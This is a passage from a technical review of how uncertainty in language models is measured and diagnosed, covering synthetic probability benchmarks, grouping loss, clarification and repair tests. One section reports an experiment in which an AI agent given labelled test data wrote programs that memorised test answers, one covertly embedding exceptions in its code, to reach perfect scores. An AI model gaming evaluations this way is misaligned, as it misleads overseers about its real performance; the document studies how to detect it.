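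On the middle setting, Dai and colleagues tested eight ordinary generative models and eight "decision models", which return a probability for a stated event instead of writing text. Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes before giving probabilities for new cases. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models produced ten of the 14 results that no other model matched at the same or lower cost.

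More examples didn't always help. In a separate comparison on peer review, increasing the number of examples from zero to 50 reduced the average divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203. The average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411, with large differences between runs. A forecaster that ignored every memo and always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would be perfectly calibrated and have a divergence of about 0.36.

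These divergences measure how well a model inferred invented rules. The designers chose the weights, so a model that knows real conferences very well could still report the wrong probabilities, especially without examples. The invented rules make the benchmark exact, but they also make its questions less like the ones users ask.

### Testing the tests

With known probabilities, evaluators can also check the measures they use elsewhere. Multicalibration error, for example, is the largest calibration gap found across many overlapping groups, such as theoretical papers or papers on narrow topics. Dai and colleagues estimated it for the true probabilities, for which the correct value is zero. The estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, although it shrank as the sample grew.

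The cause is chance variation. Among 50 papers that each have an acceptance probability of 0.86, the share accepted will differ from 0.86 by about 0.04 on average. Taking absolute values prevents gaps above and below from cancelling, and picking the largest of many gaps makes the problem worse. Expected calibration error also uses absolute gaps, so a small positive value doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Two standard methods for estimating the Bayes error, which compare each case with its most similar neighbours, also had trouble, often producing ranges entirely above the true value even with 4,000 cases.

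Exact probabilities can also show that a program has looked up the test answers. Dai and colleagues asked an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna to write a prediction program from 50 examples. In some runs, they also gave it the labelled test set and told it to maximise accuracy on those cases. One program for the credit-risk world stored a fingerprint of each test memo with its answer and got all 500 cases right. The best possible accuracy from those memos was 97.5%, and a predictor that used only the memos would get all 500 right less than once in 300,000 attempts.

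When Dai and colleagues scored the same program's decisions against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.1%. The perfect score had exaggerated how good its decisions were, because the program copied outcomes even when they had been unlikely. If a company with a 10% chance of default happens to default, the program copies "default", which would be wrong in nine out of ten such cases. Deleting the answer file cut this program's accuracy to 83.8%, which exposed it. The deletion didn't expose a covert-transfer program that had copied 11 exceptions into its own code. That program also got every case right, but its expected accuracy was 96.2%, compared with a possible 98.2%.

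### A larger model in place of the truth

For real questions, nobody knows the exact answer probabilities, so researchers use substitutes. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) estimate answer distributions from how often facts occur together in text, and other researchers collect repeated human labels. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a larger model as a stand-in for the truth.

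They gave the same text to a small and a large model and looked at the places where the small model was uncertain about the next token. If the large model was nearly certain of that token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was uncertain too, they labelled it "aleatoric-like". For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many.

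They then trained a probe on the small model's internal states to predict these labels. For LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the probe separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia articles. When trained only on those articles, it reached 0.79 on code. The small model's entropy scored 0.54, because the test compared tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain. The probe's result is somewhat inflated because the researchers left out borderline tokens. Including them reduced its accuracy on Wikipedia from 85% to about 75%.

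Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also tried a method that can be used without the large model. They reasoned that a model that lacks a fact will adopt an answer placed in its prompt, while a model that has learned that the outcome is random will ignore it. To test whether this could work, they trained a small model on an artificial task in which every answer is a single bit. If a question starts with 0, its answer is chosen at random once and then fixed, so the model could memorise it. If a question starts with 1, it gets a new random answer each time.

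In the examples shown, the model initially gave both answers about 50%, whether the question had a fixed answer or a random one. The researchers then put a copy of the question and an answer at the start of the prompt. For questions with a fixed answer, the model shifted its prediction towards the supplied answer, even when that answer was wrong. For questions with a random answer, its prediction didn't change.

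In this task, however, the first bit indicates the kind of question, and ordinary text has no such signal. On Wikipedia articles, the method had an AUROC of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For Pythia, another family of models, it was 0.53 to 0.54, little better than guessing.

The reference model also lacks knowledge, as Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues acknowledge. If neither model can identify who voiced the snake in the 1967 film, both will be uncertain, and the evaluation will label the small model's lack of knowledge "aleatoric-like" even though the film's credits give the answer. A better reference model would lead to fewer such errors, but the evaluator still couldn't count them without knowing the truth.

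### Two answers to the same question

The X-ray problem can be solved if two doctors judge each scan independently, because they disagree half the time on the ambiguous scans and always agree on the clear ones.

Johnson and colleagues use this difference to train models. They give a model two independent answers to each question and train it to predict both, with the first answer visible when it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first answer can't improve its prediction of the second, so any improvement shows that it didn't know them. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which an expert has no need to do.

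They turn the improvement into an estimate of the model's error. If q(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and q(y|y) is the probability it gives to y after seeing y as the first answer, the estimate is

V(y) = q(y) × [q(y|y) − q(y)]

For an ambiguous scan, both probabilities are 0.5 and V is zero. For a clear scan that the model can't classify, seeing one doctor's answer raises the probability of the same answer from 0.5 to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the squared difference between the model's probability of 0.5 and the true probability, which is 0 or 1. Johnson and colleagues prove that V matches the average squared error whenever the model's predictions for pairs of answers are calibrated.

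The test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the actual errors could be measured closely. A harder version scrambled the centre of each picture and added extra categories. The comparison below is with an ensemble, which estimates the error from how much eight networks disagree.

| Method and pictures | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, original | 0.014 | 0.053 |
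| Ensemble, scrambled | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best paired method, original | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Best paired method, scrambled | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled, but its estimate stayed the same. When networks share a mistake, their outputs agree, so measuring their disagreement can't detect the mistake.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. The model could truthfully describe the same digit as "that is the number 6" or "that's an even number", which differ in meaning. Grouping answers by meaning counts this variety as uncertainty. Filtering answers with the paired method led to no more false statements than the usual alternatives did. The method's guarantee depends on calibration, but the model's confidence ratio, which should never exceed 1, occasionally reached 10,000 or more on malformed text. *Do you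 understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the method to numerical predictions.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the idea from two answers to any number. Their model predicts a mixture of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For the ambiguous scans, the correct mixture puts all its weight on 50%, and for the clear scans it puts half on 0% and half on 100%. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a given mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. When this holds, the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those cases.

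The number of answers needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Two per question are enough to estimate the average variance of the outcome, because the chance that both are positive is the average of p², where p is the true probability of a positive answer. Recovering the whole mixture takes many more. For yes-or-no questions, using k answers per question adds an error of at most 1/√k, on a scale that runs to 2, so a bound of 0.1 requires 100 answers. In the credit-risk world, Dai and colleagues found that a predictor with two answers per case matched the distribution of observed pairs to within 0.017, but its distance from the distribution of true probabilities was 0.144, on a scale that runs to 1.

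Some outcomes can't be repeated, such as whether a patient recovers from an operation. Where repetition is possible, the answers must still come from the right source. If most people asked about the snake wrongly believe Mel Blanc voiced it, their answers will agree, and the paired method will treat Blanc as the likely truth.

### Grouping loss

A calibrated model can still give wrong probabilities for individual cases when it gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Grouping loss is the part of the regret that comes from this. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about films with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 140 right. It is calibrated, but it gets 90 of the 100 questions about famous films right and only 50 of the 100 about obscure ones. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, its confidence is 0.2 too low for the famous films and 0.2 too high for the obscure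 ones. The grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04 under squared error, or about 0.10 nats under log loss.

Recalibration can't correct this, because it changes every 0.7 to the same new number. Whether the error matters depends on the decision. If abstaining has a penalty of 0.4, Chow's rule is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 0.6. The model answers all 200 questions and makes 60 errors, for a total penalty of 60. A system that knew the true probabilities would answer only the questions about famous films, for a total penalty of 50 (10 from errors and 40 from abstaining). If the penalty for abstaining were 0.05, both systems would always abstain and the grouping loss would make no difference. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the regret from grouping loss, which can be used to tell when recalibration is enough and when the model needs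 further training.

An evaluator can detect grouping loss with just one label per question if the questions can be divided into groups. Counting errors separately for famous and obscure films reveals the whole loss of 0.04. If the evaluator instead divides the films by release date, and the newer half has 75 famous films and 25 obscure ones, the expected accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, and the loss found is only 0.01. A poor division can miss grouping loss but, apart from sampling noise, can't create any, so the result is a lower bound. For the X-rays, the bound stays at zero unless the evaluator has information that distinguishes the clear scans.

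Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, give estimators of grouping loss and of excess decision risk, the avoidable loss from a model's decisions. The estimates converge on the true values as the data grow, but they aren't guaranteed to be accurate on a small test. On questions with inherently uncertain answers, they found substantial grouping loss in language models. It was lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, although an earlier version of the abstract reported that such training increased it. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, also found that models' confidence errors varied between groups, and corrected each group's confidence separately.

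Melo and colleagues then used the estimated excess risk to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model. This gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than competing methods. Total uncertainty is less suitable for this because it is also high when the outcome itself is uncertain.

### When the model misreads the question

For a clear question with one answer, the reference distribution adds little. If the user names the 1967 film, the true probability of Holloway is 1 and the entropy is zero. The divergence then equals the log loss, −ln q(Holloway), which an evaluator can calculate from an ordinary answer key. The divergence is very large both for a model that always answers Reitherman because it has confused the snake with Mowgli and for a model that has learned the false answer Blanc, because both give Holloway almost no probability.

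When several answers are valid, the divergence can penalise a model that makes no errors. Suppose the question asks for any member of the cast, and the reference distribution gives four actors 25% each. A model that always answers Holloway, one of the four, is always right, which is all that matters to a user who wants one name, but its divergence is infinite because it gives the other three no probability.

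Misreading can also cause a large divergence in ProbabilityBench, where models answer with a number. Dai and colleagues told the generative models to report the probability of acceptance even when rejection was more likely, rather than their confidence in the more likely outcome. Suppose a paper has a true acceptance probability of 0.14, and a model works this out exactly but overlooks the instruction. It reports 0.86, its confidence in rejection, for a divergence of 1.31. A model with no information about the paper that reports 0.50 has a divergence of 0.29.

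A third model might report 0.86 because it has learned the wrong weights and expects the committee to accept the paper. Its divergence is also 1.31, and a more precise reference distribution would not distinguish it from the model that misread the instruction. Rewording the instruction could distinguish them, because it would correct the misreading but not the wrong weights.

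## The view that failures should be sorted by what repairs them

Scores A and B in the earlier example had the same AUROC, but A was useful for deciding when to ask the user and B for deciding when to search. On the third view, which starts from this difference, the cause of a wrong answer is whatever has to change to make the answer correct, and an uncertainty score is valid if it helps software choose that change. To apply this view, an evaluator needs only an answer key and a prompt they can edit, not a reference distribution.

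*Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) reverses this order, diagnosing the model first and then choosing a remedy. In its reference bands for the diagnosis, knowledge is "missing" if the model's average accuracy is at most 0.20, and "confused" if it is between 0.20 and 0.80. Used alone, these bands would give the wrong label in three cases. The model that guessed among the 1967 cast and was right four times in ten would be labelled confused. The model that got an unclear question "right" twice in ten would be labelled as lacking knowledge, and so would the one that misread the question and named Mowgli's voice actor every time. The method also shows the labelling model the sampled answers, which may prevent some of these mistakes, but accuracy alone can't identify the cause.

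### The repair test

A repair test starts with a wrong answer, a known correct one and a settled account of what the user meant. The evaluator samples the original question several times as a baseline, then tries four changes separately:

1. Reword the question without adding information.
2. Restate the task, so that the prompt says explicitly what kind of answer it wants, again without adding information.
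3. Clarify the question by adding the detail the user had in mind, such as "1967".
4. Supply the fact, in this case the casts of both films, without indicating which film the user meant.

If no single change works, the evaluator tries them in combination. Rewording serves as a control for the other changes, because clarifying a question also rewords it. Similarly, the supplied fact must cover both films, because a prompt that mentioned only Sterling Holloway and the 1967 film would probably change the answer from Johansson to Holloway, even though it would still be unclear which film the user meant.

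| What corrects the answer | What the result implies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The model had the fact, but the first wording didn't bring it out | The model names Holloway when the film's title comes first |
| Restating the task, after rewording fails | The model misread a clear question | Reitherman becomes Holloway when the prompt stresses that the character is the snake |
| Clarifying, after rewording and restating fail | The question was unclear and the model knew the answer | Johansson becomes Holloway when the user adds "1967" |
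| Only supplying the fact | The model lacked the fact or had learned a false one | Scattered guesses, or Blanc, become Holloway |
| Clarifying and supplying the fact together, but neither alone | The question was unclear and the model lacked the fact | The user omits the film, and the model doesn't know the 1967 cast |
| Restating and supplying the fact together, but neither alone | The model misread the question and lacked the fact | The model answers for Mowgli and doesn't know who voiced the snake |
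| Either clarifying or supplying the fact | One change probably did the work of both | The supplied fact names only the 1967 actor |
| Nothing | The cause remains unknown | The task is too hard, or the repairs were poor |

A missing fact and a false one are in the same row because the same repair corrects both. An evaluator can often tell them apart from the baseline samples, since guesses vary and a learned falsehood tends to repeat. Rewording the question also tests for accessible knowledge, which a model has if it answers correctly under at least one equivalent wording.

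An answer can also improve by luck. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the prompt, a second set of ten samples will contain at least three more correct answers than the first about 13% of the time. A rise from four correct answers to seven on one question is therefore weak evidence of a repair, and an evaluator needs either more samples or many questions of the same kind.

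### Clarifying the question

Researchers have studied clarification more than the other repairs. The method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* starts with a language model that writes several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification says that the country is the US. The model under test then answers each clarified version several times. If X is the question, C the clarification and Y the answer, the entropy of the pooled answers has two parts:

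H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + E[H(Y|X, C)]

The first part is the mutual information between answers and clarifications. It measures how much the answers differ between versions, and the method counts it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the average entropy within each version, which the researchers attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. They concede that this departs from the traditional definition of epistemic uncertainty.

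The three invented models below answer the Jungle Book question with "1967" and "2016" as equally likely clarifications.

| Answers for 1967 | Answers for 2016 | Total entropy | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway 60%, Sanders 40% | Johansson 100% | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Blanc 100% | Johansson 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Johansson 100% | Johansson 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

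The formula gives the intended result in the first row. In the second, the model has a false belief about the 1967 film, but the formula gives it the same values as a model that knows both answers. In the third, the model knows only one film and ignores the clarification, so the question appears perfectly clear. The formula measures whether clarification changes the answer, while a repair test also checks whether it makes the answer correct.

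The researchers tested whether the method could predict which questions human annotators had marked as ambiguous. With GPT-3.5 answering questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ordinary factual questions, the between-versions part had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. When they replaced the generated clarifications with the ones in the dataset, the between-versions AUROC rose to 0.898. On a second dataset, with deliberately unclear instructions, the corresponding figures were 0.813, 0.660 and 0.967. Much of the method's error therefore came from poor clarifications. The researchers also clarified the clarified questions again and found much less uncertainty, as expected if the first round had resolved the ambiguity. But both rounds used the same prompt, so the second could miss the same ambiguities as the first.

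Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, measure the benefit of clarification directly. Their test lets a system clarify a fixed share of the inputs, such as 10%. The system chooses the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores, and the evaluator records how much accuracy improves. If clarifying every input would raise accuracy by 10 points and clarifying the chosen tenth raises it by 2, then choosing by uncertainty score achieves 20% of the available gain, twice what a random choice would achieve on average.

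They also propose a score for this purpose, Intent-Sim. The model writes one clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. The score is the entropy of these answers after they are grouped by meaning. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated users meant the back of a car and 40% meant a storage box or suitcase, which gives an entropy of 0.67. The score is meant to measure doubt about what the user wants separately from doubt about the answer.

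Zhang and Choi got modest results when they tested Intent-Sim in six combinations of model and task, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. At a 10% budget, Intent-Sim captured between 6% and 24% of the available gain. They write that it beat random selection at every budget, but in their table it did so in only 12 of 18 comparisons. The AUROC for predicting which inputs would benefit from clarification ranged from 0.501 to 0.628. They attribute the low values partly to ties, since ten samples can produce only a limited number of different entropies. The prediction is also hard in itself, because clarification improves an answer only if the question was unclear and the model can answer the clarified version. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones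 would do.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, used clarification to check a diagnosis. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers disagreed substantially. A second model, o1-mini, read the ten answers and attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. For example, when the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, who replaced him that July. The answers agreed on the dates, so the variation came from the phrase "in 1920". The researchers then had the questions rewritten to clarify them and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell.

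| Dataset and answering model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA (school science), Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA (school science), GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is the same in every row and stayed the same when Llama 3 diagnosed its own answers. This supports the labels, but only on average. In the last row, the drop for knowledge gaps is 86% of the drop for ambiguous questions, so it would be hard to tell what caused a fall in entropy on a single question.

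Two features of the design help to explain why entropy fell so much for knowledge gaps. First, the researchers prompted the model to clarify questions by adding conditions or explanations "grounded in real-world facts", so a clarification could supply some of the missing knowledge. Second, they selected questions with high entropy, and some of these qualified only because the sampled answers happened to disagree. Entropy on those questions would have fallen on a second sampling even with the same wording. Resampling the unchanged questions would show how large this effect was. The selection also excluded every wrong answer that the model gave ten times out of ten, including the Reitherman and Blanc cases.

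Nan and colleagues separately tested the effect of supplying facts, using difficult physics and chemistry questions. The second model named the missing concept, a web search found a passage about it, and the researchers put the passage before the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on the uncertain physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, while Llama 3's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. Supplying facts raised accuracy as well as lowering entropy, so these results are stronger evidence than the clarification results.

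### Asking models to name the cause

Sampling answers and trying repairs takes a lot of work, and much less would be needed if the model could identify why it was unsure. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench to test whether models can do this, using over 3,500 questions from six datasets covering factual research and mathematics. The model must either answer or label the source of the problem as the question ("data uncertain") or itself ("model uncertain").

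The correct label is data uncertainty if the question as written has no single objective answer, and model uncertainty if it has one but the model fails to give it. The model uncertainty label therefore depends on which model is tested, since one model may correctly answer a question that another cannot.

Each label gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For data uncertainty, let a be the share of unanswerable questions that the model blames on the question, and b the share of failed answerable questions that it also blames on the question. After the researchers' correction for the different sizes of the two groups, the score simplifies to

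F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

The score for model uncertainty works the same way with the groups swapped. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for seven of the 18 models. In "reasoning mode", the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Facts: blames question | Facts: blames itself | Maths: blames question | Maths: blames itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
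| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and much worse at admitting their own limits. The first claim is too generous. A model that always blamed the question would have a = b = 1 and score 66.7. The best score on the factual questions was 78.2, and most models were within a few points of 66.7.

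Qwen3-235B's score for "model uncertain" fell from 84.8 to zero in reasoning mode, even though the model solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning leads a model to expect every problem to have a solution, so when it fails, it says the question is flawed. But a wrong answer with no admission of doubt also counts as a missed "model uncertain", and the model's score of 68.1 for flawed questions doesn't show which happened. The model would get that score if it called the question flawed in 52% of the unanswerable cases and none of the answerable ones it failed, or in all of the unanswerable cases and 94% of the answerable ones it failed. The effect isn't general, since GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 for "model uncertain" in reasoning mode.

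The models' explanations contained two common errors. In one problem, the task is to find two people's total chocolate production, but the problem gives one person's rate only as a multiple of the other's and never gives a number of pounds. Models introduced a variable for the missing rate and then attributed the failure to find its value to their own lack of ability. In the opposite error, models that lacked the knowledge to name the joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a particular date called the question vague or unverifiable.

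Training can reduce these errors. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct answers and correct labels on rewritten mathematics problems. Its score for attributing failures to itself rose from 23.3 to 53.5 in mathematics and from 7.6 to 20.7 on factual questions, which the training hadn't included.

Under the repair test, the main weakness of UA-Bench is that nobody tried the repairs. A model that misreads a clear question gets the same label, "model uncertain", as one that lacks a fact, although looking something up would help only the second. One of the unanswerable questions is "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?", and asking the user to clarify wouldn't produce an agreed answer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out cases with mixed causes.

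### Misreading a clear task

There is little evidence on models that misread clear tasks, because work on confusion about the task has mostly used unclear ones. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced AmbiBench, which compares how people and models work out which of two possible tasks they face. A model that chooses the wrong task hasn't misread the prompt if the prompt allows both.

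Catalogues of errors suggest that misreading is common. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that eight of ten experts raised misinterpretation of the question when they assessed a system that answers questions about research papers. Answers to a related but different question came up less often. They could easily mislead, because every statement in them may be true. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, describes models that missed alterations to well-known passages and gave a familiar interpretation.

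However, these catalogues don't isolate misreading. In one LALA item, the model has to say what "Drop the lore man" means as a reply to someone who has a long story to tell. It could mean "tell it" or "leave it out", but DeepSeek R1 considered only the second meaning and so failed to notice that the phrase was unclear. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats misinterpretation as a separate type of error, but its examples include assuming that correlation implies causation, which a model can do even after reading the question correctly.

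Cases from mathematics are cleaner because the answer to a clear problem is beyond dispute. *RePro* (2026), a method for rewriting benchmark problems, discusses the question "What value of x will give the maximum value for −x² − 6x + 12?" The answer is −3, but a model may give the maximum itself, which is 21. The rewritten version asks more directly for the value of x at which an expression reaches its maximum. The clearer wording would be a good repair for misreading, but the rewrite also changes the expression to −2x² + 16x − 5. If a model gets only the second version right, the new numbers could be the reason. A repair test would change only the wording.

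*CogMath* (2025) tests comprehension of a problem separately from the ability to solve it. Its variations include rewording the problem, adding an irrelevant condition and removing a necessary one. If a model still gives the original answer when a necessary condition is missing, it is probably matching the problem to one it has memorized. This test can expose careless reading, but it doesn't show that careless reading caused any particular wrong answer to the original problem.

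Another approach is to infer which question the model was answering. Models often restate the problem without being told to. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists "problem restatement" among the types of sentence in their written reasoning. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called Trace Inversion. A model answers the question and writes out its reasoning, then reconstructs the question from the reasoning alone. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original: a numerical similarity score, a language model's judgement, and a classifier that checks whether the original supports the reconstruction. If most checks find a mismatch, the system abstains.

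Reconstructing the question from the model's reasoning could separate two of the Jungle Book runs with zero semantic entropy. The reasoning behind "Reitherman" would be about Mowgli, so the reconstructed question would be "Who voiced Mowgli?" The reasoning behind "Blanc" would be about the snake, so the reconstruction would match the original question.

Trace Inversion gave the best decisions about when to abstain in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the nine datasets, its share of correct decisions was 0.70 to 0.76 for the four models, compared with 0.52 to 0.65 for the best rival method on each model. But these figures measure abstention, and nobody labelled which answers came from misreading. Gourabathina and colleagues treat even a missing fact as answering the wrong question, so their framework wouldn't separate lack of knowledge from misreading. They also cite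 research showing that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. An evaluator could strengthen the method by correcting the model's restatement of the question and checking whether the answer changes.

### When a repair misleads

A successful repair doesn't show what caused the failure if the change gave away the answer. Tang and colleagues set two conditions for a valid clarification that help to locate the problem. It must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" meets the first condition but not the second. Tang and colleagues treat clarifications with the same answer as equivalent, and prove that if every valid answer has at least one valid clarification, each group of equivalent clarifications corresponds to exactly one answer.

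A valid clarification therefore singles out the answer for someone who knows the facts. It leaks if it also helps a model that doesn't know them. "The 1967 film" reveals nothing about the cast, but "the version where a man voices the snake" lets a model rule out Johansson and guess. An evaluator can check for leaks by giving the clarified question to a model that doesn't know the cast and seeing whether it starts to answer "Holloway".

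The risk is greater when whoever writes the clarification can see the answers. In Zhang and Choi's translation task, GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and replies after seeing the possible target translations. In CircleClar, a method from Tang and colleagues, a model lists plausible answers, writes a clarification for each and then answers the clarified questions several times. The method keeps the answers that reliably recur. An answer could recur because the clarification hints at it or because the model has a false belief. If a model has the false belief that Blanc voiced the snake, it will write "in the 1967 film" and then answer Blanc again.

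A repair can also work for the wrong reason if it corrects two things at once. The expert schema describes misreadings that arise from gaps in background knowledge, so supplying the knowledge may also correct the reading. *QualityFlow* (2025), a system that writes programs, generates a new explanation of the problem when its code fails its quality checks. The new explanation also draws on test and debugging results, so a later success could come from a better reading of the problem or from the extra information. Clarification raises a similar difficulty when a question has several valid answers, as did 44% of the ambiguous cases Zhang and Choi examined in question answering. One example is "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" Asking "Which time?" leads to the answer the grader expects, but an earlier answer naming another winning year would also have been true.

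A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one. Zhang and Choi supplied the intended meaning of ambiguous inputs in two ways, as a reply to a clarifying question and as a rewritten input. When Llama 2 13B Chat judged whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 28.0% to 49.1% with the reply but fell to 26.6% with the rewrite. An evaluator who had tried only the rewrite would have concluded that ambiguity wasn't the problem.

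The form in which a fact is supplied also matters. On Nan and colleagues' chemistry questions, passages from a web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 37 points, while explanations written by o1-mini raised it by 0.4 points. That gap is too large to ignore, although the starting accuracies differed slightly, so the two sets of questions may not have been identical.

Nan and colleagues also inspected 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the supposedly missing knowledge. In one, it confused moles with concentrations and made arithmetic mistakes. They argue that the diagnosis was correct and that the model also lacked the skill to use the fact. They may be right, but if a successful repair confirms a diagnosis and a failed one doesn't count against it, the test can't show that a diagnosis is wrong. To support their explanation,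 they would have to show that supplying the fact and helping with the calculation together fix the answer, and that neither does so alone.

A repair test needs a fixed answer to what the user meant, and sometimes there isn't one until the conversation has produced it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the invented example of a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" an account, rejects the resulting report and can't say what was wanted instead. The request becomes a phone call and then a short summary. The manager had no settled intention, so no wording of the original request would have worked.

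## Do uncertainty scores work when questions are unclear or have several answers?

Most tests of uncertainty scores use trivia questions with one correct answer. Researchers who use other kinds of questions usually call them "ambiguous", but they use the word for two different situations. "When did the series The Office end?" is unclear, because the user might mean the British version or the American one. "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" is clear but has three correct answers: heat, fuel and oxygen.

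Most of the test questions come from two datasets. In 2020, Min and colleagues published AmbigQA, which lists the plausible answers to real search queries, and found that more than half of the queries were ambiguous. MAQA, which Yang, Yoo and Lee published in 2025, contains questions that ask for a list, such as the components of the fire triangle.

Nahum and colleagues study only unclear questions and leave out clear ones with several valid answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses "ambiguity" for both kinds. Its opening example, "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", could be either kind, since several drugs are plausible answers, but a doctor would first ask about the patient.

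### Answer probabilities from Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues wanted to check whether uncertainty scores rise as a model's answer probabilities move further from the true ones. Neither dataset included the true probabilities, so the team estimated them from English Wikipedia.

They first had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question to ask for exactly one answer and pick out a keyword. They then searched 65 million short passages for ones containing both the keyword and a candidate answer. A language model checked whether each passage supported the answer, since a passage about Steve Jobs running Apple, for example, may not mention that he founded it. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its "true" probability. For the fire triangle, 32 passages supported fuel, 31 heat and 25 oxygen, which gives 36%, 35% and 28%. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", 188 passages supported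 Elsa and 91 Anna, which gives 67% and 33%.

This produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The average entropy of the reference distributions was 1.11 for MAQA, about the same as for three equally likely answers, and 0.64 for AmbigQA, slightly less than for two. For comparison, the researchers used 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which they treated as having one correct answer each.

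The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and sampled 30 answers per question to estimate each model's probabilities. The results below are concordance scores, which give the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers either the six models or the two ensembles.

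| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR, which gives more weight to words that matter to the meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting, which tests whether an answer in the prompt sways the model | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
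| Linear probe of internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

### Why entropy reveals ignorance only in some cases

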